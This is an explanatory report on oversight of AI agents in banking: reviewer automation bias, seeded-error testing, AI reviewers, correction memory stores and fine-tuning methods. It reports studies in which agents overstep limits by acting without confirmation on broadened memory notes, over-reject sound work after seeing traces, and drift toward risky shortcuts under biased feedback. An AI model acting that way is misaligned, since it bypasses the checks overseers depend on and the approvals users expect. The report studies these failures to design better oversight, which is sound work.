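Reviewers in some jobs don't have time to check everything thoroughly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four small groups of experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses.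 The researchers didn't measure how many errors anyone caught. Focusing on known weaknesses is a sensible use of limited time, but it won't find new kinds of mistakes.

### Whether experts do better

Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from people doing unfamiliar work for small payments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people who analyse data with an AI's help. Nine studies found automation bias. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Of the nine, the few that tested experts on their own work found a much weaker effect. Many of the others used crowd workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly.

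This is encouraging for banks, but the comparison covers only a handful of studies, and the survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. The studies also differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Many of those that found automation bias asked people to predict something, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which is harder than checking a fact. Lending decisions are also predictions, and an analyst with a daily quota of alerts has some of the same incentives as a crowd worker.

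Wrong AI output can mislead professionals. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 did badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes, and 70.6% were right. Those who also got an introduction to using it took 26 minutes, and 60% were right. The consultants were using the model to do the task rather than reviewing finished work, but they also had to notice when it was wrong.

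A reviewer seems to add most by knowing something that the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did best where the person was better than the AI. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had beaten both the chatbot and people alone. On factual questions, part of that success probably came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy works less well as models learn more facts, but general knowledge doesn't include the details of a particular case, such as what a borrower said on the phone.

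Detection rates in these experiments ranged from about 30% to over 90%, depending on the error and the reviewer. None of the experiments involved credit analysts or compliance officers, so a bank should measure its own reviewers' detection rates.

### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the bank deliberately adds to a memo to see whether reviewers catch it. The bank takes memos that someone has checked thoroughly, adds one error to each, and mixes them into the review queue. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their estimated detection rate is about 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

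The bank can then estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed. If they found 42 real errors in 1,000 memos and they catch 70% of errors, there were probably about 60, so they missed about 18.

This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier and reviewers catch 90% of them, the bank will estimate that there were 47 real errors and that five got through, when 18 actually did. Difficulty varies a lot between types of error. In Lijo's tests, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a draft gave one company's figure as another's, probably because the same number then appeared twice. It caught between 44% and 67% of each of the other types, such as swapped digits or a figure for the wrong period. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, the catch rates for wrong records and ignored factors differed by at least as much.

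Swapped digits are the easiest errors to plant, so a bank that isn't careful will mostly plant those. It's better to reuse errors that the bank's reviewers have corrected before. If an analyst once removed a one-off sale from a memo, the bank can put the sale back and send the memo to someone else. Past corrections don't include the kinds of error that no reviewer has ever caught, so some planted errors should come from a specialist who has gone through a few files from scratch.

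Reviewers who know about the programme may also look harder, because there are now more errors to find. That is useful, but the measured catch rate will then be too high to apply to teams without the programme. Someone must also remove the seeded errors before a memo reaches the credit committee, and keep the seeded memos out of the agent's coaching data.

### Judging the case before seeing the agent's answer

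An analyst who calculates the coverage ratio from the tax return before opening the agent's memo can't be influenced by its figure of 1.2. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on an AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. When people formed a view first and then used the AI to test it, they relied on it more appropriately and made more accurate decisions.

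Forming a view before seeing the model's answer helps only if that view rests on some evidence. In both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, participants recorded an estimate before they saw the model's answer, but they still accepted its answer when it was wrong. In the study with 192 people, those first estimates were hardly better than guesses, so participants had little reason to defend them.

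Another ten people researched the 48 questions without seeing any AI answer. They got 73% right on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the model's answers may have moved both strong and weak researchers' scores towards the model's own 75%. If so, showing the agent's answer first would reduce accuracy most among a bank's best analysts.

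Doing every case twice would use up most of the time the agent saves. An analyst could instead make one or two key judgements first, such as which cash is recurring, and then read the agent's memo. The bank can also check the agent independently by having analysts do a small random sample of cases with its answer hidden, much like Ramp's test in which only administrators see the recommendations.

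### Smaller questions, and what Stripe measured

A reviewer can check a narrow question with its evidence attached much faster than a whole report. Lijo's model predicts that halving the time it takes to find an error, from 5 minutes to 2.5, also halves the errors that get through. For an agent with a 6% error rate, the detection rate rises from 86% to 93% and the best checking time falls from 9.8 minutes to 6.6. These figures come from a formula, not measurements.

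Stripe has built its compliance reviews in this way. Its analysts had been spending up to 80% of their time collecting documents from different systems, according to ZenML's *Production-Grade AI Agents for Financial Compliance Review Automation* (2026). Stripe found that an agent given a whole review concentrated on the wrong things, so it split each review into small questions, some of which depend on the answers to others. For each question, an agent chooses which records to fetch, reads them, decides whether it needs more, and proposes an answer. Stripe uses agents only on questions where it has tested their answers against human standards. The system logs every step, so an auditor can later see which records an answer came from.

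The human reviewer then has to answer each question, using the agent's answer only as supporting information. Later questions can build on the answers the reviewer has confirmed, which should stop some errors from spreading through a review. But the reviewer can see the agent's answer while deciding, so the reviewer's judgement isn't independent.

Reviewing with small questions also depends on asking the right ones. The warehouse memo would pass the check "Does the cash figure match the tax return?", and a link to the right line of the return would make the reviewer more certain. Asking "Does any of this cash come from a one-off sale?" would reveal the error. An expert who has seen the mistake before can add that question to every future review, so the list of questions is a good place to keep corrections.

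Phillippi and Cui (2026) report in *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* that Stripe's system cut review handling time by 26% and that over 96% of ratings were "helpful". They work at Stripe and wrote the post with Amazon Web Services, which supplies the system's models. The time savings may grow, since Stripe began with questions that an agent can answer before the review starts.

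Neither figure shows how often the agents are right. Reviewers supply the helpfulness ratings, and an answer can be helpful and wrong. Suppose an agent looks into the restaurant that deposits $9,500 in cash four times. It finds the account history, summarises two years of deposits and concludes the pattern is seasonal, but misses a second account with the same owner. The summary saves the analyst half an hour and gets a good rating. If the analyst also misses the second account, the ratings won't show the error.

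Reviewers can rate 96% of an agent's answers helpful when only 90% are correct. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are correct and reviewers rate them all helpful. Reviewers miss the errors in four of the ten wrong answers and rate those helpful too. They notice that the other six are wrong, but rate two of them helpful anyway because the agent found the right documents. That makes 96 helpful ratings, six of them for wrong answers. Ratings can also understate accuracy, because a correct answer that tells the analyst nothing new may not seem helpful.

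The time saved is also ambiguous, because reviewers finish sooner both when the agent has gathered the documents for them and when they check less, as the consultants with GPT-4 did. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with a missed error. If a review used to take 60 minutes, a 26% cut saves about 16 minutes. If one more review in 100 now contains a missed error, the change saves time overall only if that error takes less than about 1,600 minutes, or 26 hours, to put right, and a missed money-laundering case could easily take longer.

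*How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening* (AWS News Feed, 2025) reports that the agents screening Amazon's own transactions reach 96% accuracy, 96% precision and 100% recall, and handle 60% of cases automatically. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real matches, and recall is the share of real matches that get flagged. These are the right things to measure, although the 100% recall counts only the matches that somebody knew about. Stripe could produce similar figures with fairly little extra work. Its reviewers already answer every question themselves, so it could hide the agent's answer in a random few percent of reviews and compare it with the reviewer's.

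### Second reviewers, critiques and debate

In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which limits how much a second reviewer helps. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated, since both would miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 45%. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 85%. False corrections also nearly double if either reviewer can reject a memo.

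A second reviewer therefore helps most when they have different knowledge or information from the first. In the money-laundering test from the previous section, the senior practitioner objected to nine outputs on one step and the junior to only one. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second also makes sense, because an approval can influence the second reviewer just as the agent's answer influences the first.

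Another model can write a critique that lists possible faults for the reviewer to check. In the closest test among these experiments, by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 106 freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check GPT-4's answer. They got 73% right, against 74% for those without the list. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help, so the lists may have taken time that the freelancers would have spent better on their own ideas. A stronger or separately trained critic might do better. But the critic can miss the same things the agent missed, so a bank should test it on seeded errors before analysts depend on it.

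In a debate, the reviewer reads a case for each side. In the researchers' other study, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. They were more accurate than the rest when the model's own answer was wrong, and not clearly less accurate when it was right. Overall, they were 73% accurate, against 69% for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis that produced the result for wrong answers.

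Other experiments have found larger benefits from debate, but they compared it with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, far more often than a useful agent is wrong. When Recchia and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no published test in which people judging a leading model did better with such a method than by reading the model's preferred answer. Still, asking an agent for the best case against a loan takes a bank little effort, and having to explain why the coverage ratio might be too high could lead the agent to check where the cash came from.

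### AI reviewers that reject correct work

A bank can also have a second model approve or reject the agent's work before a person sees it. The agent often supplies a trace, its own written account of the steps it took. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that some models became too suspicious when given a reassuring trace.

The researchers gave five models 19 tasks that they call compliance-style, although the tasks don't involve regulation. In each, an assistant recommended a restaurant, and the model had to use customer reviews to check it against a user's requirements, such as price and service. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the model was always shown the evidence for this. The researchers varied only the assistant's trace, from none to a long account in which the assistant claimed to have verified each requirement.

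The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations with every kind of trace. But they rejected 39% of the good recommendations when they saw no trace and 60% when they saw the most detailed traces. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad stayed about the same, and they only became more ready to reject. The effect varied widely between models. One went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to 96%, while two Claude models changed much less.

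At those average rates, adding a detailed trace to each of the 1,000 memos in the earlier example would send about 200 more sound memos back for rework and catch at most one more error. The worst-affected model was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so a bank couldn't use its confidence to filter out the wrong rejections.

Much of the problem came from poor labelling. The reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about, and the model gave that as its reason in about 60% of the false rejections. When the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, the false rejection rate with the longest trace fell from 96% to 65% for the worst-affected model and from 58% to 30% for another. The equivalent in a credit file is to label every figure with its company, period and source document. Longer traces still caused more false rejections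 in three of the five models after this change, so a bank should also test its AI reviewer on memos it knows to be sound, with and without the agent's trace.

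## Storing corrections as instructions and memory

The quickest way to use a correction is to write it down where the agent will read it, without changing the model. A bank that wants its agent to leave out one-off asset sales can add that rule to the agent's instructions, where it applies to every memo. The bank could instead add the rule to its credit policy, but the policy also applies to staff, so the person responsible for it has to approve the change. If the bank puts the rule in a memory store, the agent sees it only when it searches for a similar case.

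Instructions suit the few rules that nearly every case needs. They work less well for hundreds of exceptions, because the model has to read all of them each time. A memory store can hold thousands of lessons, but the agent may miss the right one or apply the wrong one. A correction stored either way can take effect the same day, while training the model takes much longer. The bank can also undo the correction by deleting a sentence.

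### How a correction reaches a later case

*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes step by step how one such memory store operates. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who wrote the paper, work for The Memory Company, which makes the store.

The cycle starts when a case closes. The agent can't save anything during the case, because it might record a confident mistake. Feedback then arrives, either as a verdict or as a correction. The agent goes back over the finished case with this feedback and writes a rule that links a situation to an action. The rule from the warehouse memo might be:

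*When a borrower's cash includes money from selling a building it doesn't normally sell, then leave that money out of the debt service coverage ratio.*

The "when" part must include an observable detail that distinguishes this case from similar ones. The "then" part must copy the important values from the correction exactly, and a program rejects the rule if any are missing. An agent that knows only that it failed may record what to avoid, but its instructions forbid it to guess the right answer. The agent stores each rule with a question that a later agent might ask, which makes the rule easier to find.

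In a later case, the agent searches the store before it replies to the customer. If it finds a relevant rule, its instructions require it to follow the rule or explain why the rule doesn't apply. When the case closes, the agent rates the rules it found, and useful ones rank higher in later searches. The ratings depend on the outcome, so even a convincing rule gets a bad rating if it supported a failed action.

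When two rules cover situations that look alike but need different actions, the agent combines them into one rule with a branch for each situation. A bank could have such a rule for asset sales, with one branch for one-off sales like the warehouse and another for routine ones like the car-rental company's.

### Which cases, and which part of the agent

Such a system needs a way to determine which later cases a correction applies to (scope) and which part of the agent to change (assignment). Both terms come from *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, in which the data company Databricks describes its own question-answering product.

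In its example, a user asks how to get the week number from a date, and the agent suggests a function that works in several databases but not in PostgreSQL, which these users have. An expert comments that the answer should work in PostgreSQL. That comment should also affect the answer to a later question about the difference between two dates, but not the answer to one about which charting software to use. The product keeps all comments and retrieves the relevant ones for each new question.

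A rule that is too broad creates new errors. Suppose 50 of a bank's next 1,000 memos involve an asset sale. In 40 of them the sale is a one-off, and in the other ten it is a normal part of the business. A rule about warehouses might fix only five memos, while a rule about all asset sales would fix 40 but make the other ten wrong.

In one example from IBM, a stored lesson helped with a case that differed from the original. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that tried to submit an expense claim with a receipt in HEIC, an image format the system didn't accept. It had to convert the receipt and submit the claim again. When another employee later sent a receipt in a different unsupported format, the assistant retrieved the lesson, converted the file first and submitted the claim only once.

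Assignment depends on why the output was wrong. In the PostgreSQL example, the product changes both the search for documents and the writing of the answer. If it changed only the writing, the agent would have to answer from documents about the wrong database. The same wrong coverage ratio could call for any of these changes:

| Why the ratio was wrong | What to change |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored a policy that excludes one-off sales | Its instructions or memory store |
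| The policy counts all cash received | The policy text |
| The spreading tool put the sale in the wrong row | The tool |
| The sale agreement wasn't in the file | The collection or search of documents |

A memory can hide a faulty tool for a while. If the agent learns to move the figure to another row, its memos will be right until someone repairs the tool, and then the memory will make them wrong.

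The bank also has to decide how many lessons the agent should see at once. Jayaram and colleagues had models write lessons from their own practice tasks in a set of simulated apps, then tested the models on 168 other tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the tasks without lessons, 82.7% with a summary of 12 lessons, and 89.3% with all 191. The summary had left out lessons that came from a single case, which made up most of the 191. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9% without lessons, 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons, and 55.4% with about 29 selected ones, though the last two scores differ by only about seven tasks. Still, it makes sense to keep every lesson in the store and test how many the agent can use.

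### Verdicts and corrections on 97 banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested their memory store on the banking part of tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and changes records in a bank's database. A task succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The agent could always search about 700 policy documents, so any improvement was beyond what those documents alone provided.

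The researchers gave the agent the same 97 tasks in each of four rounds. One version had no memory, another learned only from a verdict after each attempt, and a third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The versions with memory kept their lessons from round to round.

| Model and feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Chance that a success repeats next time |
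|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 0.064 | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 0.103 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 0.170 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 0.248 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 0.397 | 62 | 0.83 |

Corrections helped much more than verdicts. Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 tasks on all four attempts. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, but only five with verdicts. A verdict of "wrong" rules out one action, but the agent still has to find the right one.

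The results on the 22 tasks are less impressive when viewed individually. The agent solved 13 of the tasks only once in four attempts. It solved three on the first attempt, before receiving a correction on that task. Only four followed the ideal pattern of one failure and then three successes.

The learning was also unreliable, as shown in the last column of the table, which the researchers call the hold rate for the versions with memory. After Mistral Large solved a task with the help of corrections, it failed the same task about a third of the time on the next attempt. Its hold rate was higher with verdicts, probably because most of the tasks it solved that way were ones it could sometimes solve without memory. If a bank's agent gets the next case right, it may still not have learned the lesson.

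Lessons from one model also helped the other. Mistral Large scored 0.289 with the lessons Sonnet 5 had saved, higher than with its own. Sonnet 5 scored 0.314 with Mistral's lessons, compared with 0.248 without memory. A bank that switches models may therefore be able to keep its memory store, but would have to repeat any fine-tuning.

The feedback in this experiment was always right, by design. Real reviewers make false corrections, such as the 19 out of 61 in the previous section's example. This system would save each false correction as a "verified rule", which the agent is instructed never to contradict or weaken.

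The agent also met the same tasks repeatedly, although the simulated customers varied their wording. In the first round, it could already use lessons from earlier tasks on later ones. But in that round Mistral Large solved only nine tasks with corrections and six without memory, while Sonnet 5 solved 26 and 22. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no clear sign that lessons help with new kinds of task. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's tasks have too little in common. They ran each version only once and have a commercial interest in the result, but they have released their data and code.

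The source of feedback can matter a great deal, as a test in finance shows. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had agents work for a simulated investor with a detailed trading strategy in mind. Each agent had to ask about the strategy, find market data, test the strategy on past prices and deliver a report. The investor signed off on 23% of 150 sessions, but programs that checked the data and recalculated the results found a serious fault in every one. A memory store that relied on the investor's approval would have kept the approved sessions as examples to follow. When an agent with a lasting memory instead received feedback from the benchmark's own evaluation, it learned all ten tasks, none of which it had passed at first.

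### What experts prefer and what is correct

Databricks tested whether feedback carries over to new questions. Using a list of what experts would want, its researchers wrote 32 short comments on answers about the company's software. They then gave the product new questions and had language models score its answers. Feedback adherence, which measures whether an answer meets the experts' expectations, rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%. Answer completeness, which measures how well an answer matches a factually correct reference, rose by 12 percentage points.

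The first score started low partly because the product had no information about what the experts wanted. Its rise shows that a few comments can broadly change an agent's behavior. The second score is better evidence of whether the answers became more correct, but it rose much less. Databricks was testing its own product, and the summary gives no margins of error.

An analyst reviewing a credit memo may ask the agent to put the coverage ratio in the first line, which is a preference, or to take a warehouse sale out of the ratio, which corrects an error. A bank that measures only whether the agent follows its reviewers' comments will count both changes as improvements. It will also count a reviewer's mistaken correction as an improvement each time the agent repeats it. The bank therefore needs to check the agent's work separately against documents and written rules.

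### How stored lessons cause new errors

An agent can derive the same lesson from many cases and still be wrong. IBM's system counts the cases behind each lesson and can prioritize lessons with high counts. One high-count lesson was to keep reading a paged list until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the software sent five items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had completed without memory.

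With that lesson, a compliance agent might read only one page of the restaurant's transactions and miss most of the $9,500 deposits. The count measures only how often a lesson came up, so ten analysts who share a misconception can give a false lesson a count of ten.

Agents also save people's claims as facts. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested this with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two kinds of personal agent. In a first chat, a user made a doubtful claim, such as that clearing a cluttered room should never involve throwing things away. The researchers deleted the conversation, kept any notes the agent had written, and asked three questions in a new chat. Averaged over four measures, the agent's answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when it had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. Part of this gap may exist because some claims are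 both easier to save and easier to believe, but it was still 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into an established fact. In 25%, it left out who had made the claim. The latest models relied on claims less often, but saving a claim still raised the rate at which they relied on it from 16.8% to 40.8%.

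Suppose the restaurant's owner tells the bank that business is seasonal. If the agent saves this as a fact about the restaurant, the next investigation will begin from the owner's explanation as though the bank had confirmed it. The agent may be even more likely to save a reviewer's wrong correction, because reviewers usually phrase corrections as procedures. One of the two kinds of agent saved 77% of the claims that users phrased as procedures, but only 7% of those phrased as opinions.

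Even an accurate note can be dangerous if the agent applies it in the wrong situation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agents asked for confirmation, the user told them not to bother asking, and they usually wrote a note about this. The researchers then gave them simulated tasks with much higher stakes, each with a problem they would discover only by checking.

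Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of cases when they had no notes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of cases and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. In one example, a user asked Sonnet to apply the settings for about $1.2 million of supplier payments, which would have gone to an unverified account. Sonnet never applied the settings unchecked in ten attempts without a note, but it did so in all ten attempts with a note from a task that involved deleting some test results.

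A model judge rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction. But narrow notes led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones (79% versus 86%), so a bank can't find all the dangerous notes just by reading them.

Feedback about quality can spread in the same way. When users described how uncritical feedback had harmed them, the resulting notes raised the share of sound arguments in which Opus 4.7 claimed to find a flaw from about 1% to 60%. A credit agent that remembers one analyst's complaint about leniency could start finding fault with sound borrowers.

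Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the problem and gave the agent its notes automatically, so the rates don't show how often it happens in practice. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, failed to ask the user before acting in about 5% of cases with notes, compared with about 1% without them. Even that rate is too high for payments, but a bank can set its software to require confirmation regardless of the agent's notes, much as nCino's product waits for an analyst before locking a borrower's figures.

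An agent can also get worse over time if feedback always favours the same kind of answer. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models memory stores that mixed accurate and misleading entries. Each of the 191 test cases, some in finance, had three rounds of related questions or tasks, and the agent's response went into the store after each round. In one version, the store also received feedback from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution.

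A language model judged about 75% of first-round responses unsafe, both with and without the biased feedback. By the third round, the figure was 88% with the biased feedback and 80% without it. These figures are averages of the individual models' results. The paper's summary gives a lower first-round figure with biased feedback, 71.6%, which would make the increase look larger. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may resist misleading entries better.

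Reviewers can bias their feedback without meaning to. If account managers complain whenever the agent asks a borrower for more documents, but nobody reports the times it should have asked and didn't, the store will fill up with reasons not to ask.

### Repairing and preventing bad lessons

Correcting the stored note works better than telling the agent in conversation that the claim was wrong. Mao and colleagues compared several fixes on one model, MiniMax-M3, in the two kinds of agent. The table shows how often the agents still relied on the user's claim in later answers on the same subject.

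| Repair | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

These differences look small partly because the agent had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Across all subjects, the rate was still 30.0% for Hermes-Agent and 32.6% for OpenClaw when the agent hadn't saved the claim, so requests to edit the notes removed most of the harm that saving had added. But about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two such requests, so a bank's staff should change or delete the entry themselves and check that the old claim is gone.

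Treating every note as unverified worked best in this experiment, but it could also make an agent ignore good corrections, which wasn't measured. Strongly instructing the agent not to save the claim worked about as well as editing the notes later. A bank could apply this by saving a correction only after a second person or a document has confirmed it.

A note is also easier to correct if it includes the evidence for its conclusion. Suppose the agent saves "this borrower's coverage is 1.2", and an analyst later points out that the cash figure includes a one-off sale. The agent can't calculate the right ratio from that note. If it had saved "$600,000 of cash, including $150,000 from a warehouse sale, against payments of $500,000", it could work out that the ratio should be 0.9.

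Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this by planting errors in problems such as adding up a shopping list. The model then received a note with either the wrong total or the list, and a correction that identified the mistake without giving the answer. With only the total, models could not recover the right answer. Four of the eight confidently repeated the wrong total, although they declined to answer when they had no note. When a fairly weak model was given a single instruction to keep the source in its notes, 49–88% of the corrections succeeded.

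Giving the agent a way to correct its own memory helps too. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for rewriting misleading entries and, for question-answering cases, a web search to check them. With biased feedback, this cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unsafe third-round answers from 80% to 30%, while safety instructions alone cut it to 66%. Even with the tool, the share rose from 19% in the first round to 30% in the third.

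A bank can also test a lesson before storing it. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which a second agent drafts a lesson after each task and uses read-only tools to check it against the live data. The system records each lesson's source, scope and certainty. For the warehouse rule, the second agent could look up other borrowers that had sold assets, find the car-rental company and narrow the rule before saving it.

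The researchers tried this on 40 questions about a database whose structure changed halfway through. The agent answered 39% correctly without memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with checked memory. Memory clearly helped, but the 70% figure has a margin of error of 16 points, so the test can't show whether checking the lessons raised accuracy further.

Some lessons will need a person to repair them. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the faulty lesson about pages by hand, as an instruction for the agent to set the page limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then completed the task it had been failing. Their system can't automatically detect wrong or outdated lessons, and they say they wouldn't leave such a system running unattended without that ability. They also found that, in one IBM product, a fault had stopped the agent from saving any lessons. Nobody saw an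 error message, and an early evaluation had concluded that memory made no significant difference. They now recommend checking that the number of entries in the store grows.

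## Training the model on expert judgements

A memory store works well for corrections that fit in a sentence, but some expert judgements can't be stated that briefly. A senior analyst can often see which of two credit memos weighs the risks better without being able to give a rule for choosing it. A bank can train the model on such judgements instead. The model can imitate corrected outputs, learn from pairs of better and worse outputs, or practise on cases and receive a reward based on the experts' standards.

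### Imitating corrected outputs

For imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, the bank uses outputs that its experts approved or corrected. The training program goes through each output token by token and minimises this quantity, added up over all the tokens:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | the case and the expert's text so far)

The warehouse memo states a coverage ratio of 0.9. If the model gives "0.9" a probability of 20% at that point in the memo, "0.9" adds 1.6 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 80%, it adds 0.2.

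This is the simplest method, and it can use edits that analysts make anyway. But the formula gives every token equal weight, so if an analyst changes three tokens in a 2,000-token memo, nearly all the training goes into text that the agent had already written. The agent also learns to copy whatever the expert did, including edits that the file doesn't support, as in the study of clinical notes described earlier.

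Another weakness, described in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026), is that the model always continues from the expert's text during training but from its own text in use. If the agent puts the warehouse sale under recurring income early in a task, it may have no training example of how to recover, because the experts got that step right.

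### Learning from preferred and rejected pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two outputs for the same case, one that the expert preferred and one that the expert rejected. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the case, y⁺ the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one. The model being trained assigns an output probability π, and a frozen copy made before training assigns it probability π₀. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

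For each output, the formula takes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. The loss falls as the preferred output's ratio rises relative to the rejected output's. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the corrected memo three times as likely and the original half as likely, the loss falls to 0.61 when β is 0.1.

When an analyst edits the agent's draft, the bank gets a pair of outputs to train on, with the draft as the rejected output and the analyst's version as the preferred one. The text before the first change is the same in both versions and cancels out of the formula, so this method makes better use of a small edit than imitation does.

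However, the loss depends only on how likely the preferred output is relative to the rejected one. It also falls if both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, so the model can drift towards a third version that nobody has reviewed. The model also learns from every difference between the two outputs, including ones the expert didn't notice or care about. In Airbnb's pilot, training on preferred replies made the model's replies more helpful but their citations less accurate.

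Many preference labels are also wrong. *PORT* (2026) cites estimated error rates of 20–40% for commonly used datasets, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives rates from 3.6% to 47.8% for human-labelled datasets. The range is wide partly because many of these preferences are matters of taste, with no agreed right answer. In the earlier example of a bank's review process, nearly a third of the corrections were wrong.

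One variant, conservative DPO, allows for this by assuming that each label has some chance of being reversed. If the bank sets that chance at 30%, the loss is lowest when σ is 0.7, so training does not push the two outputs further apart beyond that point. This limits the harm from wrong labels but also weakens the effect of correct ones.

### Reinforcement learning and groups that teach nothing

In reinforcement learning, the model can learn from the mistakes it actually makes, because it trains on its own attempts. But training can need hundreds of thousands of scores, far more than experts can give. The bank therefore needs an automatic scorer, such as a second model trained to predict experts' preferences, or one that scores each attempt on the experts' rubric.

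In a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same case. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, Aᵢ is its advantage, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts passes and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the passing attempt has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others has about −0.4.

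When every attempt gets the same reward, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the group. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a paper from the asset manager Vanguard, calculate how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is

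p^G + (1 − p)^G

If an agent has a 10% success rate on a task, the chance that eight attempts all get the same result is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%. Sixteen attempts would cut this to 19% but take twice the computing. With eight attempts, the chance is also 43% at a 90% success rate, and it is 61% for an agent that gets 94% of its memos right. A pass-or-fail reward therefore wastes the most effort on tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

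### Vanguard's rubric

Bansal and colleagues wanted a reward with more than two levels that needed little of the experts' time. They trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. A fixed search system then found documents, and a second model, also fixed, used them to write the answer.

They started with about 100 graded rewrites, chosen so that some found the answer and others missed it. The grader scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on whether the documents it found answered the question, then scored four criteria on the same scale to explain why the rewrite had worked or failed.

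| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 |
| Keeps the important names, dates and terms | 0.25 |
| Adds terms that narrow the search | 0.25 |
| Is a single clean line of text | 0.15 |

The researchers put these criteria into the instructions of a judge model, which scored new rewrites. The rubric reward is the weighted total of the scores, each divided by two. A rewrite that scores 2, 1, 1 and 2 gets 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15, or 0.75. The full reward blends this with an automatic score based mainly on how high the answer appears in the search results:

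R = a × R_retrieval + (1 − a) × R_rubric

The researchers tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for a.

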